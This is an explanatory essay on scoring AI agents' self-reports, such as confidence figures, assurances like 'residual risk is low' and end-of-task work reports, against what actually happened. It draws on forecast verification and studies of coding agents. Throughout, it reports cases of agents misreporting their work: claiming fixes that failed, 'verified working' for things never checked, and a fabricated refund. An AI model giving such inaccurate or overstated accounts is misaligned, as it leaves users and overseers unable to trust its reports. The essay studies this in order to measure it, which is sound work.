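# Scoring what AI models say about their own reliability against what happens

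## What models say about their own work, and what it means to score it

A self-report is any statement a language model makes about its own work, ability, conduct or chance of being right. For example, a model that answers a question may add that it is 90% sure. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. When it finishes, it usually reports what it changed and whether the change worked. Scoring a self-report means comparing it with what happened. The comparison matters more as people watch less of the work. A developer who comes back an hour after handing over a task often reads little besides the agent's account.

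A coding agent might finish a task by saying "the bug is fixed and the remaining risk is low". This is an assurance, meaning a self-report in words, without a number, that encourages the reader to rely on it. Its two claims can be wrong in different ways.

If somebody can reproduce a bug, they can easily test a claim that it is fixed by running the failing case again. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real session in which a user reported missing-table errors from a database. The agent added calls to create the tables and reported that the tables would now exist before anything queried them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had added the calls, but its routine discarded every chunk of database commands because each chunk began with a comment.

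"The remaining risk is low" is much harder to test because it doesn't specify the risk, the period, or the probability. Suppose the reader takes it to mean "at most a 2% chance that this bug returns within a month". If the bug returns next week, that doesn't refute the claim, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Discrediting it would take a record of many fixes. If the agent had described fifty fixes this way and nine broke within the month, that would be strong evidence against the claim, since a 2% risk would lead us to expect about one.

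### Five kinds of self-report

For scoring, the useful way to sort self-reports is by the evidence that settles them.

| Self-report | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Account of work done | "I read all forty files" | The transcript: the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results |
| Stated probability of success | "80% likely that this patch works" | A later check, such as tests that the agent has not seen |
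| Claim that a fix will hold | "This error will not come back" | Follow-up over time |
| Claim that little risk remains | "The remaining risk is low" | Many trials |
| Promise or prediction about the model's own conduct | "I will leave the test files alone" | What the model does afterwards |

Agents' accounts of work they have done are the easiest to score, because the evidence already exists when the agent makes the claim. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents sets of files to review and compared each final report with the transcript. They counted a claim to have read a file in full as false if no line unique to that file appeared in the agent's tool results. This test does not consider the agent's intentions or the quality of its review. The records are sometimes incomplete, though. Yang and colleagues collected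 395 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. They could not classify 56 of these because the surviving records did not show what state the work had been in.

A stated probability of success can't be scored from the transcript alone, because the scorer has to wait for the outcome. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) report four estimates of success for a coding task whose patch ultimately failed: 72% before any code existed, 78% midway, 92% on the finished patch, and 85% from a reviewer told to look for bugs. The estimates came from separate agents running on the same model as the agent that wrote the code, so "self" here means the model, not the particular run. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) has the acting agent state its confidence at each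 step and scores each statement against the outcome of the whole episode. Long tasks often allow several acceptable moves at any point, so it may be unclear whether a given step was correct even when it is clear whether the task succeeded.

A claim that a fix will hold also covers a period of time, called its horizon. The claim can be proved wrong at once. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent rebuilt a plugin, tested its start-up in 19 milliseconds with a mock client in place of the real program, and assured the user that it would start normally. The user's next attempt hung. A fix can also work today and fail in three weeks, when somebody loads an unusual file. If the fix still works but the horizon hasn't passed, the claim has not been refuted, but it has not been confirmed either.

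Claims of low risk need many trials to test because a few good outcomes are consistent with a wide range of risk levels. If each run of a program has a 1% chance of failure, ten runs in a row will all succeed about 90% of the time. If the chance is 5%, they will all succeed about 60% of the time, so ten clean runs are only weak evidence that the risk is 1% rather than 5%.

Promises normally have to be scored against later behaviour, but some can be scored as soon as they are made. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that answers "I will remind you tomorrow" when it has no scheduler and will not run again until the user writes. Anyone who knows which tools the chatbot has can tell that this promise is empty. The wording also affects when a statement can be scored. "Reminder set" is a report of completed work, which can be checked immediately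 against the tool calls. If the agent instead promises "I'll remind you" and has used a working scheduler, the scorer has to wait until tomorrow to see whether the reminder arrives.

The claim "the bug is fixed" can mean that the agent changed the code, that the error is gone now, or that the error will stay gone. An agent can be right about one of these and wrong about the others, so the scorer has to choose a meaning beforehand.

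### Calibration, discrimination and base rate

Much of the vocabulary for judging stated probabilities comes from weather forecasting. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide that meteorologists maintain, explains most of it. Four terms are enough to begin with.

The base rate is the share of comparable cases in which an event occurs. If an agent repairs three out of every ten bugs of a certain type, the base rate of success on that type is 30%. Anyone who knows this can forecast 30% for the next bug without looking at it, so the agent's own estimates are useful only if they are more accurate than that forecast.

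Calibration, which meteorologists call reliability, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an agent gives each of ten patches an 80% chance of working and eight of them work, it is calibrated at that level.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases that succeed than to the cases that fail. An agent that gives a 60% chance of success to every patch that works and 50% to every patch that fails discriminates perfectly, although its numbers are badly calibrated. By contrast, an agent that gives itself a 30% chance of fixing each bug, and fixes three in ten, is perfectly calibrated, but its numbers don't help a reviewer who has time to inspect only a few patches choose which ones. JWGFVR's example of a forecast with high quality and little value is one of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season.

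Overconfidence is the amount by which the average stated probability exceeds the observed success rate. An agent that states 70% on average and succeeds 40% of the time is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Kaddour and colleagues found that all three models they tested were overconfident. Subtracting the same amount from every estimate can close the gap, but it keeps the estimates in the same order, so the agent becomes no better at telling good patches from bad ones.

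None of these terms applies to a single claim. The patch's failure doesn't show that the model's 92% was wrong. If the model is well calibrated, eight of every hundred patches it rates at 92% will fail, and this may have been one of them. A single outcome can refute only a stated 100% or 0%.

A single outcome still carries some evidence. On a task involving a web browser's dark-mode setting, Kaddour and colleagues' estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success before any patch existed and 82% after seeing one, and the patch failed. The earlier estimate implied a 55% chance of failure and the later one 18%, so the failure favours the earlier estimate by about three to one. That is only a weak reason to prefer early estimates in general. Across a hundred tasks, estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made after it in all three models,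 but the difference for any one model was small enough that it could be due to chance.

So a score describes a set of claims and depends on which claims are in it. Suppose an agent gives every task an 80% chance of success, but half its tasks are easy and succeed 95% of the time, while the other half are hard and succeed 65% of the time. Overall, 80% of its tasks succeed, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But it is underconfident on the easy tasks and overconfident on the hard ones, and a team that gives it only hard tasks will see 65% of them succeed. JWGFVR warns about pooling unlike cases for this reason, but also notes that small sets give unreliable results, especially for rare events. Separating unlike cases makes each set smaller, so no rule about set size avoids both problems.

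An agent that states its confidence at each of forty steps produces forty numbers but only one outcome. Hathidara notes that treating the steps as independent makes results look more certain than they are. A good score supports some trust in the same model's next claim of the same kind on similar tasks, but someone still has to check that claim to know whether it is true.

### From quiz answers to whole tasks

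Early studies of this kind tested language models on quiz questions. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, found that the probabilities T5, BART and GPT-2 gave to their answers were a poor guide to whether the answers were right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, got more encouraging results from larger models at the AI company Anthropic. They had a model propose an answer and then give the probability that it was correct, which they called P(True). They also trained models to produce P(IK), for "I know", which is the probability of answering a question correctly, without reference to any particular answer. P(IK) usually came from an extra classifier on top of the model, not from a number the model wrote. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, word problems and short programs. The larger models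 were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, but P(IK) was often poorly calibrated on types of question that its training had not covered. By 2026 researchers had moved on to whole tasks. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) proposed estimating an agent's chance of success from its entire run instead of its final output, because an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong tool, can ruin the later steps while the agent remains confident in the result. Kaddour and colleagues extended P(IK) to P(IS), for "I succeed", to cover jobs that take many edits, commands and test runs.

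### Success, truth and sincerity

A quiz produces only an answer to judge, but an agent produces both a piece of work and a report about it, and the report may not match the work.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline's customer-service agent that tells a customer it has updated the reservation and processed a $686 refund, when the database has no record of either. Advani calls this false success. In an honest failure, the agent fails at a similar task but admits that it cannot do it, or passes the customer to a human. A benchmark that scores only the final state of the database gives both agents zero, but the difference matters to the customer, who can still get the refund another way after hearing the truth.

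An agent can also do the work correctly and then report it falsely. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection correctly created four new to-do files but reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. Yang and colleagues conclude that evaluations should score the task and the report separately.

A further question is whether the model believed its own report. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define "accuracy" as the match between a model's belief and the facts, and "honesty" as the match between its statement and its belief. So a model can be honest and wrong, or can know the right answer and lie. They first put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to state something false, such as writing a press statement. To find out what it believes, they then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms,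 adding two indirect questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. If the answers show no knowledge or disagree, they record "no belief". Otherwise, they compare the belief with what the model stated under pressure.

This is a workable but limited stand-in for belief. The neutral answers are still things the model says, only without the pressure, and the method needs a fact that one can ask about repeatedly out of context. It would be awkward to apply to a remark at the end of a long coding session. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran a code-checking tool, filtered the output down to a line showing that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error. Judging from the transcript, the agent could have misread the line, or it could have held no view at all about whether the code was clean.

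Forecasters have long made the same distinction. Allan Murphy, a pioneer of forecast verification, wrote in 1993 that a forecast can be good because it matches the forecaster's best judgement or because it matches what happened, and he treated these as separate qualities. Outcomes are evidence of the second. Tests can show whether the bug is gone, and the transcript can show whether the agent did what it reported, but neither reveals what the agent believed when it wrote "fixed".

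This is not much of a loss for somebody deciding whether to accept a patch, since a sincere mistake leaves the server just as broken as a lie would. Sincerity matters more when people want to use a score to predict how reliable a model's reports will be under new conditions. A model that is merely mistaken will probably make similar mistakes on similar tasks, whoever is asking. But if a model distorts its reports when it has something to gain, it could score very well in tests where it gains nothing, and that score would be a poor guide to its reports when it does stand to gain.

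## Writing an assurance as a claim that can be settled

To score an assurance, a scorer must first decide what would make it true or false. A claim is resolvable if a named source of evidence will show whether it is true by a stated time. Most assurances aren't resolvable because they leave out at least one of seven things: the proposition, the object and version it concerns, the operating conditions, the time horizon, the source of evidence, the probability, and the circumstances in which the claim is void and therefore left out of the score.

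### What goes wrong when a part is missing

The proposition has to describe something that two people would recognise in the same way. One agent that Yang and colleagues studied reported building a list with "infinite scroll", which normally means that more entries appear as the user scrolls down, but the user had to press a "Load more" button. A model asked to look for unfaithful claims in the agent's report found nothing clearly wrong, and somebody who only wanted to reach every entry might agree. The claim "The next entries appear at the bottom of the list without a click" would have been clearly false.

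When an assurance leaves out the object and version, real work can be counted towards the wrong thing. In another session, an agent pushed a repair and reported that it was "already on that PR" (pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project). The pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent created the repair, so the merged code didn't contain it. A different agent pushed a fix and reported that a production system was "deployed and healthy". It had run a real health check, but on an older commit (a saved version of the code), and the old process was still running. If these agents had named the commit, a reader could have caught both errors by comparing two identifiers.

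Operating conditions matter because the same change can work when a service is used one way and fail when it is used another. One agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000, then told the user to refresh the page and search again to see everything. But the page always requested 100 results, so the new default never applied there. A scorer who queried the service directly without giving a limit would have judged the claim true, even though the user would have found it false on the page.

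If a claim that a fix will hold has no time horizon, it can be refuted but never confirmed, because the bug could still return later. In practice the scorer has to stop checking at some point, and one who stops after a week will count more fixes as successful than one who stops after a year.

The source of evidence needs to be named before the results are seen, because sources can conflict and anyone who chooses between them afterwards is choosing the score. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent had to make sure that certain database tables had the same indexes, which are structures that speed up searches, whether the tables were new, rebuilt or recovered. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent announced that all tasks were complete. A later reading of the code showed that, for tables whose keys were already in the new form, the code stopped before restoring their indexes.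 The agent's claim is true if the tests settle it and false if the code does.

The void conditions cover events that make a fair test impossible. Suppose an agent gives a 90% chance that a service will run for a month without crashing, and the team retires the service on day four. Four days without a crash are weak evidence about a month, so counting them as a success would give the agent too much credit. But if the service had crashed on day two, the claim would be false even though the team retired the service later. The conditions also have to be independent of the failure that the claim is about. "Void if the service receives unusual input" would void the claim for most of the crashes it was supposed to rule out.

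Some test environments fix nearly all of this before the agent starts. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) turns five published AI papers into research tasks, each with starting code, a written goal and a grading program. In one task, the agent has 12 hours and $10 to improve the scores on twelve kinds of materials-science text analysis. If the agent reports that its method beats the existing ones, the grader can settle the claim, and a separate auditing agent looks for signs of tampering with the grading code. The environment also supplies a base rate. An agent running on GPT-5, a 2025 model, beat the existing methods in one of 15 runs, so it would have needed a good reason to forecast an 80% chance of success. However, the grader can settle only claims about what it measures, and most everyday coding tasks have no grader.

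Yang and colleagues recommend that reports of completed work name the artifact or revision, the conditions of the check, the record that supports the claim, and whatever remains unverified. A claim about the future also needs a time horizon, a probability, and the conditions that would void it.

### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts have a quick way to check whether a claim is clear enough, called the "clarity test", which Ronald Howard set out in *Decision Analysis* (1988). A claim passes if a clairvoyant who can read every future newspaper and every measuring instrument could say whether the event happened, without asking what you meant. Howard later specified that the clairvoyant has perfect knowledge but no judgement, and so can't fill a gap in the wording by guessing what a sensible person would have meant.

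The assurance "the file importer is now robust" is too vague to settle. Even a clairvoyant who knew every file the importer will ever be given, and what will happen each time, would have to ask which files count and whether rejecting a damaged file with an error message is a success or a failure. The clairvoyant could settle a more specific claim without asking anything, such as "version 2.3 will either import each of the 500 damaged files in the test archive or reject it with an error message, without crashing".

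"Production ready" is harder to settle because it contains a standard as well as a prediction. A clairvoyant would know how many outages the service will have next month, but not how many its owner would tolerate. The phrase could mean that the service meets a checklist, such as handling 200 requests a second and having a tested way to return to the previous version, or that it will have no outage longer than five minutes in its first 30 days. A service can pass the checklist and still go down in the first week, so the scorer has to pick one meaning or log two claims.

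In "this should work", the word "work" needs the same treatment as "robust", but "should" causes a different problem. The clairvoyant knows whether the program will work and doesn't need "should". If "should" expresses a probability, no future newspaper will report whether that probability was right. Howard discussed the clairvoyant's inability to provide probabilities in *Response to Comments on Howard (2004)*. In scoring, the test therefore applies to the event, and the speaker has to state the probability separately. "The residual risk is low" fails the test for the same reason, until somebody specifies the event.

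A claim must pass the test, but it also needs a source of evidence that the scorer can consult. "No user will lose a document this year" is reasonably clear to someone who sees everything, but a scorer sees only logs and complaints, and a user who loses a document may never mention it.

### Words that stand for probabilities

Vague words like "should" caused problems for intelligence agencies long before language models existed. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent recalls that in 1951 he and his colleagues wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". When an official asked what odds they had in mind, Kent said he had meant about 65-35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent's colleagues had all agreed to the wording, but when he asked them what odds they had meant, their answers ranged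 from 20-80 to 80-20.

Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that tied phrases to numbers. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. At the bottom, "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about 5. Some people pinned the chart to their office walls, others laughed at it, and a group Kent called the "poets" objected that it gave language a false precision. Kent gave up on getting people to agree on a vocabulary.

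Even if everyone had adopted the chart, it would be too coarse for claims that little risk remains. Its lowest band runs from about 2% to 12%, so fixes that fail one time in fifty and one time in nine would get the same phrase. Labels such as "low", "medium" and "high" have no fixed numbers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) similarly criticize the US Department of Homeland Security for sorting terrorist threats into "elevated", "intermediate" and "imminent" without clear equivalents in probability.

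Intelligence analysts agreed less about the probability expressed by "should" than about "will" or "likely" in a survey by David Wark. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, he surveyed 240 analysts and 63 policy officers, and treated a word as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of respondents gave a number within 10 points of the most common answer. Among the analysts, "will" met this standard, with 91% close to the most common answer of 100, and so did "likely", with 83% close to 70. The most common answer for "should" was also 70, but only 54% were close to it. The other 46% put "should" below 60% or above 80%, or declined to give it a number. The analysts were judging the word by itself, and developers reading about a patch might agree more closely, or less.

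Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, ran a similar exercise on 19 language models. They asked each model ten times to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven expressions, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. "Should" was not among the expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most on "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. For the other expressions, the models tended to give higher numbers than people, including for "unlikely" and "improbable". If a model writes that a failure is unlikely, a reader may therefore infer a lower risk than the model would assign to that word. The size of this gap is uncertain because Petridis and colleagues used only one wording for the instructions.

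They also gave a model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number and Claude Haiku 4.5's were within 15, while Mistral-7B, a small model, missed by 27. A model that always answered 50 would miss by about 25. So for the better models, a word keeps much of the information in a number, at least when the conversation contains nothing else.

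### Assigning a number or asking for one

Someone scoring old reports has only the words to go on. They can assign a probability to each word, but the result then depends heavily on the numbers they choose. Suppose an agent wrote "this should work" a hundred times and was right 60 times. If "should" means 60%, the agent was perfectly calibrated; if it means 70%, the agent was overconfident by 10 points, and if it means 80%, by 20. Wark's respondents would have supported any of these readings.

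It's better to leave the word as it is and count how often the claims that use it come true. If 60% of an agent's "should" claims come true and 95% of its "will" claims do, then its wording separates riskier claims from safer ones, and a reader can take its "should" to mean about 60% on similar tasks. This requires many claims on such tasks. Someone who must assign numbers to the words anyway, for example to compare several agents, should choose them before seeing any outcomes and check whether other reasonable numbers give the same ranking.

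Using a second model as the translator adds another source of error. Petridis and colleagues describe earlier work by Belem and colleagues, in which models gave the same probability word a higher number when it was attached to a statement they believed. People do this too, but much less. If the translating model shares the agent's mistaken belief that a patch works, it may therefore give "should" a higher probability than the agent's wording conveyed.

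For new claims, asking the agent for a number avoids all of this. In *War and Chance*, Friedman argues that intelligence analysts should also give numbers, and single ones such as 75% rather than ranges such as 70% to 85%. He thinks official lists of probability words encourage vagueness. But a number given on request isn't a translation of what the agent would have written unprompted. Asking may change the rest of the report, and the answer depends on when the question comes, as it did for Kaddour and colleagues' estimating agents. Petridis and colleagues compared words with numbers in the abstract, so their results don't show whether a model that writes "should" about a particular patch would also say 70% if asked about it. The requested number is still the better record, because it is explicit and the agent chose it. Keeping the original words beside it would let someone study how the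 two relate.

### The plugin that should have started

Case r5260 in Yang and colleagues' collection shows how much a hedge changes. The plugin, for the coding tool OpenCode, passed a start-up test with a mock client and then hung for the user. The agent wrote that it "should start normally", asked the user to try again, and closed by assuring them that it would start without hanging.

This claim can be scored despite the hedge. The context supplies nearly every part: this build of the plugin, in the user's own copy of OpenCode, on the next attempt, with the user's screen as the evidence. The clairvoyant could easily say whether the plugin started, and it didn't. Only the probability is missing. If "should" meant 70%, then three in ten such claims ought to fail, and one failure is very weak evidence against the agent. If the closing assurance overrode the hedge and meant certainty, one failure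 refutes it. Yang and colleagues are closer to the second reading. They grant that "should" and the request to retry preserved some uncertainty, but judge that the closing assurance went too far.

They faulted the claim because a test with a stand-in can't establish that the plugin starts with the real services, not because of the probability. A scorer could have reached this verdict before the user tried the plugin, and it would have stood even if the plugin had started. A claim, even a hedged one, can be scored separately on whether the evidence supports it and whether it comes true.

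"Should" can also work as an escape clause, because an agent could say afterwards that the plugin would have started if the real client had behaved like the mock one. That would be a fair void condition in a claim about the mock test, but the user wanted to know about OpenCode, where the plugin would have to run with the real client.

Yang and colleagues suggest a more faithful report, which gives the result of the mock test and adds that "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked." This report is accurate and makes the next step clear, but it contains no forecast, so it would have been just as true if the plugin had started. A user deciding whether to try the plugin now or ask for more work might also want a forecast, such as "I put the chance that it starts on your next attempt at 60%."

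### Rewriting "The race condition is fixed; residual risk is low"

A race condition is a fault that depends on the timing of simultaneous operations. Suppose an online shop sometimes sells its last item twice because two orders arrive together and the code checks the stock for both before recording either sale. A stress test with simulated buyers oversells the item in 5 of 1,000 runs. The agent then changes the code and reports, "The race condition is fixed; residual risk is low."

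"Fixed" could mean that the fault no longer appears in the test, or that it won't appear in the shop. "Residual risk" could mean the chance of another oversold item, or the chance that a customer suffers from one. The log below replaces the sentence with three claims. The shop and the numbers are invented.

| Log field | Stress test | Overselling in the shop | Harm to a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
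| Claim | The test will oversell in none of 1,000 new runs | The nightly stock check will record no oversold item | No customer will pay for an item that the shop cannot send because it was oversold |
| Object and version | Order service, commit 7c1e | Order service, version 3.8 | Order service, version 3.8 |
| Conditions | Build server, 32 simulated buyers | Live web orders | Live web orders |
| Horizon | Tonight | 30 days from release | Orders from the same 30 days |
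| Evidence | Build server's log | Stock check's log, read on day 31 | Refund records marked "oversold", read on day 45 |
| Agent's probability | 97% | 90% | 97% |
| Void if | The server stops before run 1,000 with no oversale so far | The shop withdraws version 3.8 or takes fewer than 50,000 orders, with no oversold item so far | The same events occur, with no such refund by day 45 |
| Outcome | Blank | Blank | Blank |

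Each entry should also record the agent's original sentence, the model's name, the time of writing and the source of the probability. The source matters because the original sentence doesn't include a probability, and if a person rewrites the claim and fills in 97%, the score partly measures that person's judgment. The cleanest procedure is to have someone draft the events and the agent supply the probabilities.

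The stress test needs 1,000 runs because the fault was rare even before the repair. If the repair did nothing and each run still had a 0.5% chance of overselling, 100 runs would show no overselling about 61% of the time, but 1,000 runs would do so less than 1% of the time.

The two claims about the shop also have to be consistent. A customer can't pay for an oversold item unless the shop oversells one, so the chance of harm can't exceed the chance of overselling. Here the chance of harm is 3% and the chance of overselling is 10%, which implies a 30% chance that a customer will pay for something the shop can't send if overselling recurs. If the staff rarely notice an oversold item before taking payment, that 30% is too low, and the agent should revise at least one number before the log closes. Overselling on a single night could make both claims false, so they aren't two independent tests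 of the agent.

The claims have to be logged before their outcomes are known. Otherwise, whoever fills in the log will know that the shop oversold an item on day twelve, and may remember the agent as less sure than it was, or decide that the traffic that day was too unusual to count. A simple safeguard is a file that people can add to but not edit, with corrections entered as new, dated entries. The log should include all claims of the chosen kind, even those that later become void, because a log of only the memorable claims would be little help in judging the agent's usual reliability.

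Whether the remaining risk is low depends on how much harm a failure would do, which the table doesn't show. A T-shirt shop might accept a 3% chance of one wrongful charge in a month, while a pharmacy might not accept the same chance of running out of a patient's medicine. The log can be used to test the 3% figure, but not to decide whether it is low.

### What stays unscorable, and how to count it

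Some statements can't be made scorable by rewording them. "The code is much cleaner now" is mostly a judgement of taste, though someone could score a narrower claim about the code's length or its number of duplicated functions. "Edge cases may remain" is compatible with every outcome. Kent made the same point by noting that it is "possible" for any horse to win a race, however poor its chances. He wanted analysts to keep the word for important events whose odds they couldn't estimate. It is a useful warning when used that way, but nobody can score it.

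Other statements are clear enough but lack evidence. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection was trying to repair silent audio and stated as fact that a particular browser component produced a silent stream. A later version that bypassed the whole chain of components played successfully, but this didn't show which component had been at fault. A separate test of that component might have settled the claim, but the user had working audio and little reason to run one. Claims about what would have happened without a repair are also hard to settle, unless somebody kept the old version and can run it under the same conditions. But a scorer can judge promises that the agent has no means to keep by checking the agent's list of tools.

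If scorers drop unscorable assurances, an agent can look more reliable by being vague. Suppose two agents each give 100 assurances. One is specific in 90 and right in 72 of those, or 80%. The other is specific in 20 and right in 19 of those, or 95%. The vaguer agent scores higher, but its score leaves out 80 assurances. If all 80 were false as readers understood them, its true rate would be 19%, and if all were true, 99%. The same calculation gives the more specific agent a range of 72% to 82%. These figures don't show which agent is more reliable, so a scorer should publish the number of unscorable assurances alongside the success rate.

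Counting every unscorable assurance as false would remove the reward for vagueness, but it would also punish agents for lost records and for admitting that they don't know why the audio failed. When the event is clear and only the probability is missing, as with the plugin, the scorer can instead enter the base rate for similar cases. A vague "should" then gets the score anyone could have gotten without looking at the work, and an agent that can estimate better than the base rate does better by giving its own number. An agent whose estimates are worse than the base rate would still gain by staying vague, so the scorer also has to report how many numbers were missing.

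Yang and colleagues propose testing the scoring method by writing three reports on the same work: one overstated, one faithful and one with too many hedges. All three should receive equal credit for the task but different reporting scores. Yang and colleagues also warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims favours omission. In one case an agent reported adding a tooltip, a small pop-up explanation, in seven places, but at one of them it had added only the supporting code. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the falsehood but also hide the work the agent had done. A faithful report would list the six places where the agent added the tooltip and state that the other has only the supporting code.

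The most direct remedy is to let the reader choose the questions the agent must answer. A team could require the agent to state in every bug-fix report whether the original failing case now passes, and to give the chance that the bug will return within 30 days. The agent can still write whatever else it likes, but a missing answer will be easy to see. Standard questions will miss risks specific to one task, such as a fix to the stock counter that slows down the checkout, so the team would still need to read the rest of the report.

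## Checking reports of finished work against the record

An agent's message at the end of a task mostly describes work it has already done, and the transcript usually contains the evidence needed to check it. The hard part is finding the right evidence and deciding how much of each claim it supports.

### Checking one claim at a time

A work report is an agent's account of what it has done so far in a task and what that achieved. A report often mixes true and false statements, so the scorer first splits it into claims that can each be right or wrong.

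*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the AI research organisation Transluce, searched about 8,600 real coding sessions for misleading reports and other misconduct. Transluce's instructions to its judging model include a session in which a user complained that a new "Memories" link was missing from a web page's sidebar. The agent found that the code had never gone live, deployed it, and listed several things under "Verified working", including creating a memory, searching the memories, and the link in the sidebar.

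The scorer then finds the tool calls and results that are relevant to each claim. The agent created a memory and received a record with an ID, and it ran a search and received results. But when it requested the page with the sidebar, the server redirected it to a sign-in screen, so it never saw whether the link was there. The transcript supports the claims about creating and searching memories, but not the claim that the agent verified the link.

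The evidence also has to concern the same object, conditions and version as the claim. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But the user wanted to update a pull request that followed a branch in a contributor's fork, a separate copy of the project. The agent had pushed to the main repository, so the pull request hadn't changed, even though the tests and the push were real. In another session, an agent reported that a tool would no longer offer to restore sessions that already belonged to the project's main branch. It had written a filter to remove them, and its tests passed. But under one condition, the program returned before building the list that the filter needed, so the filter removed nothing.

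After matching the evidence to the claim, the scorer gives the claim one of four labels.

| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The record shows what the agent claimed, for the same object, conditions and version | "Search works", after a search that returned results |
| Contradicted | Evidence that applies to the claim shows it to be false | "Done", when the pull request never received the changes |
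| Beyond the evidence | The record doesn't refute the claim, but doesn't justify its scope or certainty either | "Verified working" for a link the agent couldn't see |
| Undecidable | The surviving record doesn't show the relevant state | A claim about a screenshot that nobody kept |

Deciding when a claim goes beyond the evidence takes judgement. One agent reported that installing a project's packages had generated a lock file, which lists the exact version of each package. The file hadn't existed before, the installation succeeded, and the installer normally creates such a file. Yang and colleagues accepted the claim, but their automatic checker flagged it because the agent never looked for the file afterwards. Accepting it seems right, because requiring a separate check of every routine side effect would deny agents credit for inferences that any developer would make.

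Scorers also need a rule for claims that nobody tested. Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if it is a false or unsupported claim about the agent's own actions and results, but a missing test alone doesn't make a claim unfaithful. Transluce is stricter about claims that something works or passes, and counts them against the agent if it never tried the thing out. Under both rules, "all tests pass" is a bad claim if the agent ran no tests. The rules could give different verdicts on "the form now handles empty input" if the agent wrote sensible code for that case but never ran it.

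The label should describe the claim at the moment the agent made it. Transluce counts "all endpoints working" as misleading even if the agent corrects itself three turns later, since the user may have acted on the claim before the correction. Later evidence can still help settle whether the claim was true, but only if it concerns the same state of the work. If someone edited the code in the meantime, a test that fails today is weak evidence about yesterday's report.

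A supported claim may also be much narrower than what the user wants to know. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built new agents from written requirements. In ten of the tasks, the builder started from an empty workspace and had two sample cases to practise on, and the finished product was then tested on six hidden cases. Builds that ended practice with a score of 90 or more out of 100 averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. The builder of such a product could accurately report its high practice score, but a claim that the product met the requirements would have gone far beyond the builder's evidence.

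### What goes wrong in real reports

Yang and colleagues checked claims one by one to find out what kinds of unfaithful claims agents make. They started with 1,221 passages that other researchers had marked as inaccurate self-reporting in SWE-chat, a public collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They drew the 395 challenged and admitted claims from these passages.

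The user's challenge and the agent's admission show which statement was in dispute, but not what was wrong with it, and an agent might concede a point just because the user insists. So Yang and colleagues compared each claim with the record. They could classify 339 of the claims but not the other 56.

| Category | What the agent got wrong | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success (235 claims, 69.3%) | Called the work complete or correct when a required part was missing or faulty | 110 |
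| | Promised behaviour that fails under a condition the claim covers | 71 |
| | Treated an edit or a partial check as proof that something works | 56 |
| Misreported observations (45 claims, 13.3%) | The result of a check | 21 |
| | Whether or when an action happened, or what it changed | 13 |
| | A quantity | 11 |
| Faulty technical explanations (42 claims, 12.4%) | Presented an unproven cause as established | 25 |
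| | Stated an incorrect rule about how a tool or program behaves | 17 |
| Misattributed evidence (28 claims, 8.3%) | Credited work or results to the wrong object | 13 |
| | Credited work or results to the wrong version | 12 |
| | Named the wrong source | 3 |

The counts add up to slightly more than 339 because some claims have more than one fault. Two researchers coded the claims independently. Their agreement averaged 0.757 across the eleven subtypes, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

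Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated which actions the agent had taken, so a checker that just confirmed that the agent ran the commands it listed would miss nearly all of these problems. To catch overstated success, the scorer has to compare the work with what the user asked for. In one case, the user wanted dropdown menus for choosing a domain. The agent updated a form, passed a build and reported "All changes are in place". But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes. The build couldn't have revealed this because it doesn't test whether the agent found every control.

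Faulty explanations pose a different problem, since they can mislead the user even when the work is fine. One user asked why a tool's closing message was missing. The agent replied that the tool doesn't print the message in dry-run mode, in which it only simulates its changes. The user then produced a dry run that contained the message, which refuted the agent's claim but left the original question unanswered.

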